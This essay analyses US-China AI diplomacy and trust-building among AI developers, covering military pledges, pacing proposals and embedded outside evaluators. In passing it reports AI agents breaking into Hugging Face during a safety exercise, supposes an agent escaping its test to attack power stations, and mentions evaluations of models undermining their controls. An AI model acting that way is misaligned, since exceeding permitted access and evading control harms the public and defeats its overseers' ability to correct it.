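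The following day Bessent said on television that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans "involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and not to let AI act alone in major military operations. China's account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems.

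The two governments had published nearly the same text in September, but in November they published no joint text on military AI, and only the American side described a military pledge. Xi may have agreed to the pledge in private, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a specific promise.

Even under Bessent's version, the governments would still have to define which operations count as major and say whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both could sign such a pledge and continue nearly everything they are doing. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American use of military AI and drones.

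Bessent was clear that the pledge had nothing to do with the race. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that the United States "must stay ahead" and that Chinese models were dangerous. He also claimed that any AI attack one sees comes from Chinese models, which was false, since in July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Jervis described leaders who cannot see why their own side's arms alarm others, and Bessent is a good example because he overlooked an attack by American systems only four months after it happened.

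### Guardrails for two countries

Trump had long said that regulation would hand the AI race to China, but on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He told an interviewer that he wanted "moderate regulations", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. At the same press conference he said that whoever won in AI would win, and that China should get only older chips.

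The offer was also limited to the two of them. His administration has consistently rejected global rules for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and presents itself as the champion of poorer countries that want a say. Each position suits its country's interests. An American government that believes it is well ahead does not want other countries voting on rules for its companies, and China gains influence from a forum in which most members share its dislike of American export controls. Two governments can restrain each other without a global body, but no outside party would witness any promise between them.

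By early December neither the guardrails nor the military pledge had a published text. It was unclear whether officials had held the promised November round of the AI dialogue separately from the leaders' meeting. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* had predicted that the chip dispute would affect that round. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House met the American companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety accord, and that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

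Trump and Xi were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, by July officials had already described the summit as a backdrop for their meeting, and the United States had cut back the rest of the agenda. The summit was their next chance to put the November announcements in writing. Their trade truce was to expire on 10 January 2027.

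### Which acts were costly

Few of these acts were costly signals of peaceful aims.

| Act | What the sender gave up | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, from 2022 | Sales to China, every year | Washington is determined, for reasons that remain open to dispute |
| Permission to sell H20 and H200 chips, 2025 | A little of its lead, in return for revenue | Very little, since the stated aim was to make China dependent |
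| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | Almost nothing | Neither leader wants to be seen handing nuclear decisions to a machine |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Little until one side reports an incident | Both want to avoid an accidental crisis |
| Xi's welcome for Trump after the new chip rule, November 2026 | Some risk of looking weak at home | Beijing wanted calm relations that month |
| Pledge on military AI, November 2026 | Nothing until somebody defines it | Hardly anything |

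The chip controls, the most expensive act in the table, made China more suspicious. Xi's welcome probably comes closest to a gesture of goodwill that required some sacrifice, because he gave it days after a rule that his ministries had condemned. But a hostile China would also have wanted a calm November if it needed time to build up its chip industry.

Both governments' beliefs about AI have visibly changed. In 2024 Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic, but by 2026 their president was asking for AI to stay under human control. The Trump administration went from ignoring the subject to setting up a dialogue on it. There is much less sign that either government thinks better of the other, though they have shown that they can deal with each other anyway. After two summits and a dialogue on AI, American officials still called Chinese models dangerous, and Chinese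 officials still accused the United States of suppressing their industry.

### Cooperation that needs little trust

The incident channel is the most promising of these arrangements, partly because it is modest. Even a hostile government would join, since an accidental war would not serve its plans. Joining therefore proves nothing about a country's motives, but the channel can work without that proof. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons after promising in 1971 to tell each other at once about any accident that might set one off.

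Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel might be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to handle the messages. The American companies' accord deals with audits and internal controls, so it would not by itself supply those reports.

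A government that receives a message still needs some trust in the sender. Suppose an American AI agent escapes its test and starts shutting down power stations in Guangdong, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack might say the same. Beijing would have more reason to believe the call if it came before Chinese engineers had traced the attack and included what they needed to stop it, which an attacker would not want to give away. Even an honest government would take a risk by sharing that information, because it would expose weaknesses in its own systems. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect such information.

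A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel run by engineers might survive a political quarrel better than one between ministers, but nobody has tested this.

Rendall and colleagues would like cooperation to include joint research on safety, which they think might succeed even if every attempt to limit AI fails. If both countries know how to keep an advanced system under control, it matters less which builds one first. But some methods for controlling AI systems also make them more useful, so officials would have to decide which findings were safe to share. Cooperation also requires both sides to fear the same thing, and in Geneva they did not.

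### What public statements cannot reveal

China's statements that it is not racing to superintelligence are nearly worthless as evidence, even if true. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China is secretly racing. Perhaps 90 per cent of governments that were not racing would deny it, and 80 per cent of those that were racing would also deny it. After hearing China's denial, the official should lower the estimate only to 37 per cent. Chinese officials should treat American promises of restraint in much the same way.

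Statements also have more than one audience. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he may be talking to voters, investors or Xi. Between September and November 2026 he rejected guardrails, announced some with China and promised victory, so an analyst in Beijing could find support for almost any view of American policy. Chinese announcements, by contrast, are so consistent that outsiders cannot tell whether the leadership is divided. Outsiders know about the Shenzhen agreement mainly from one minister's television interview and a few lines from a state news agency.

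Data on chips, electricity and construction are harder to fake, and inspections would provide more. Together they would show what each country can build, but not what its leaders intend to do with it. Xi and his colleagues may not have decided whether they want superintelligence, in which case there is no plan for even the best spy to discover.

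## The record of AI developers towards one another

Governments usually wait decades to release records of how they judged a rival. Some comparable records from AI companies are already public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024, and the dispute led to the release of emails its founders had exchanged since 2015.

### Fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world.

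Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk feared its founder, Demis Hassabis. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024) reports that in February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

These messages show both decisions in a security dilemma. The founders judged that Google could not be trusted with AGI, and they responded by building a competitor. Like the players in Tan's model, Altman assumed that somebody would go ahead, which made going first look like the responsible choice.

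OpenAI's founders also wanted to look strong. Altman and Brockman planned to raise 100 million dollars, but Musk urged them to announce a billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), the nonprofit actually raised less than 45 million from Musk and a little over 90 million from other donors. Anyone at Google who planned around the announced figure would have overestimated the new rival's funding several times over, much as American analysts once overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

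By 2017 OpenAI's founders feared one another. Musk wanted to run the organization, and two co-founders objected that he would hold too much power if it achieved AGI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded him that he had worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", a phrase quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Their objection applied even if Musk meant well, since a person with that much power might change his mind. Patell and Guest call the same worry about states the type-shift problem.

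### Distrust of motives and distrust of competence

Dario Amodei, who had overseen research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and started Anthropic with them in 2021. They say they wanted a different approach to making AI safe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that several groups were going to be able to build powerful AI anyway, so how they built it mattered enormously. He thought a careful company could lower the total risk by setting an example.

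Musk objected to DeepMind because of what Hassabis might do with AGI if he controlled it. The account Anthropic's founders give is mainly about care and method. A developer with good intentions can still train a system that escapes its control, so a company that distrusts only a rival's competence will ask for test results and access to the training process. If it distrusts the rival's motives, good test results may alarm it further, because a would-be dictator needs a safe and obedient system. It would want to know who can give the system orders and who can dismiss the person giving them.

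The two kinds of distrust are hard to separate in practice. Someone who thinks a rival is careless may suspect that this is because it puts profit first. The founders also have a stake in their own accounts. Musk's emails became public during a fight over control of OpenAI, and Anthropic attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for caution.

Each of these founders tried to make AI safer by starting another laboratory. OpenAI was a response to DeepMind, Anthropic grew out of OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with five teams is more dangerous than one with two. It is hard to judge whether the new companies' safety research has made up for the extra competition, because nobody can observe what Google would have done alone.

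Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade-off if even the best company's practices fall well short of what is needed.

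### Rules that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise that it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would be settled case by case, but the charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

A suspicious rival could expect little from this promise. OpenAI would decide whether the rival was value-aligned, and its founders had started the company because they thought the leading laboratory wasn't. The promise therefore covered only a rival that OpenAI already trusted, and it required nothing of OpenAI until somebody came close to AGI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause as one of the ways the company's structure encouraged good behaviour. But Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI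 left the promise out of the principles it issued in April 2026. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. By that reasoning, helping one trusted project to finish first would be a mistake.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides what protections a dangerous model needs. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

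This clause is a mild deterrent, because a rival thinking of cutting corners can see that its advantage might not last. The danger is that companies may misjudge each other. Suppose two companies both follow such a rule, and each scores 80 out of 100 for its safeguards. Each underestimates the other by 10 points and stays 5 points above its estimate. The first company estimates the second's score at 70 and drops to 75. The second then estimates the first's score at 65 and drops to 70. The scores keep falling, while each company sincerely believes it is the more careful one. OpenAI's other conditions should interrupt such a slide, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

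In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A rival close behind should therefore expect Anthropic to keep going, and a rival that catches up makes a pause less likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, leaders similarly take fewer precautions as their lead shrinks. The weaker promise is at least easier to believe, since few people would have expected a company to stop while its competitors passed it.

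### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the following day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

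The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not promise to do so. No company gave anything up when its staff signed, or when OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. But each company could see from the letter that many people inside its rivals shared its fears, which a promise from one chief executive could not have shown.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If that is right, every company is untrustworthy in Kydd's sense, and only enforcement, not reassurance, would help much. But a company that would slow down if its rivals did is in something closer to Rousseau's stag hunt, and it needs to know that they will. Altman's statement after the breach that "we may have to pace the rate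 of AI development" fits either game, because a company that meant to exploit its rivals' restraint would also recommend restraint.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he thought every developer should act as if it had been responsible for the attack. He counted his own company among the possible sources of danger, which is close to what Booth and Wheeler mean by security dilemma sensibility.

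His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this step lets others watch what Anthropic does, but that slowing down always depended on others.

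Altman replied the same day that independent evaluators were a great idea and "we will do the same", according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Singh also quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right". Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back the release of new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would protect the public from a dangerous product but leave rivals just as afraid of what a company had in its laboratory. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

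Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Such a delay may well cost Meta sales. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company delayed a model for safety or because it wasn't ready, and Meta made no promise about its next model.

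Zuckerberg did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence two weeks later, together with the leaders of Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor and report to an independent board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes Zuckerberg calling it "a significant positive step". All of them could sign because the accord didn't require any company to slow down. It is voluntary, and as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could pass while meeting quite different standards.

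### What the companies had done by December

In October, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators roughly the access that its own risk teams have. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, received this access along with company computers and office space. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports these terms, and also that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought much more control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access, and some need the company's approval to publish.

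METR had already been studying Anthropic under an earlier arrangement, and it published a result in November. After about 11 weeks of looking at internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), even though the company's chief executive wanted the industry to slow down.

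Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is good, but the redactions also mean that rivals have to trust METR on the most important figure.

On 16 November OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its own evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual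 property and choose which staff Apollo can interview, and that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, so outsiders should at least learn how much it could not see.

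On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the training delay let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

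Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. The 14-day rule would slow research less, since the previous model can keep helping in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost hostile to Amodei's plan.

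Outsiders cannot check the delay directly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that new versions of its products still appeared on schedule. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October for its share sale, where a false statement could expose it to legal action.

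| Step in 2026 | What it cost | Who could check it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | Nothing to the companies | Nothing to check, since nobody promised to slow down | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, October | Some secrecy, and control over bad news | METR, apart from redactions | OpenAI promised the same and began narrower pilots |
| White House accord, September | Mostly the cost of audits | Auditors that each company chooses | Six companies signed |
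| Anthropic's training delay, November | At least six weeks | Almost nobody outside Anthropic | Google had kept releasing models |

Access for evaluators is the best example of reciprocity in the table, and also shows its limits. Altman made his promise within hours, before anyone had defined employee-like access, and OpenAI worked out the terms two months later. The companies had already matched each other to some extent before any of these pledges. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

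### The case that pacing serves the leaders

Critics attribute these appeals to self-interest. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that his proposals would let established companies form a cartel, because large developers can afford to comply with heavy regulation and new ones can't.

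An equal speed limit would tend to keep competitors in their present order, so a company that is behind has the same reason to be suspicious as the Chinese officials who saw American proposals as a trap. The limit would also protect the leader from the most alarming possibility in a race, that a rival's AI suddenly starts improving itself faster.

Self-interest does not show that Amodei is insincere. A frightened leader and a greedy one could both have written his September essay, so the essay alone should hardly change a rival's opinion of him. The later steps are somewhat better evidence of sincerity. A company interested only in protecting its position would want rules that bind others, would avoid delaying its own model while Google released new ones, and would have little reason to let METR report that it was accelerating. But a six-week delay is a small sacrifice for a company that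 may gain customers, recruits and friendly regulators from a reputation for caution.

Commercial interest can make a promise more dependable. If Anthropic profits from being known as careful, a rival can expect it to stay careful as long as that reputation is worth more to it than moving faster. The rival should worry that this will change, most likely when Anthropic thinks it is close to a decisive lead.

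### Where companies differ from states

Herz's dilemma begins with groups that have no authority above them, but the American developers are subject to Congress. It could impose the same limit on all of them, so none would have to trust the others to keep it voluntarily. Amodei has outlined such a law, with audits, evaluators inside each company and limits on recursive self-improvement, but it had gone no further by the end of November. A law of this kind would also move some of the distrust to the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would be able to switch it off.

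Courts can force companies to reveal the kind of private thinking that, as Rosato stressed, states can keep hidden. OpenAI's founders probably never expected their rivals to read what they thought of Google, but a lawsuit made their words public while most of them were still running AI companies. Another lawsuit may reveal more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

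Staff move between companies far more freely than officials move between hostile governments. Anthropic's founders knew from the inside how OpenAI worked. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Another of its researchers, Joe Benton, had left shortly before to work on independent evaluations. People who leave make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise. They may also hold on to old quarrels, and an executive who left a company because he distrusted its leaders could be especially slow to believe that they have changed.

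Rivals can also share an inspector. METR has now worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each company knows that its inspectors have some basis for comparison. Governments have found shared inspection much harder to arrange, although the AI companies choose their own inspectors and can end the arrangement.

In other ways companies are less free than states. Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law, whereas governments can sign arms treaties. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, may forbid this, and existing exemptions for joint research would only partly protect the companies. Amodei therefore wants the government to grant a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to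 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

Investors also constrain developers. Directors owe duties to shareholders, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic has more room than most to accept slower gains because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can legally weigh a stated public purpose against profit. But since November its shareholders have been able to sell whenever they think a rival is pulling ahead.

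A company that delays a model on its own needs no permission from competition authorities, but it runs the full risk that its rivals will use the time to overtake it. An agreement to delay together would reduce that risk, though for now it is more likely than a solo delay to lead to a court case.
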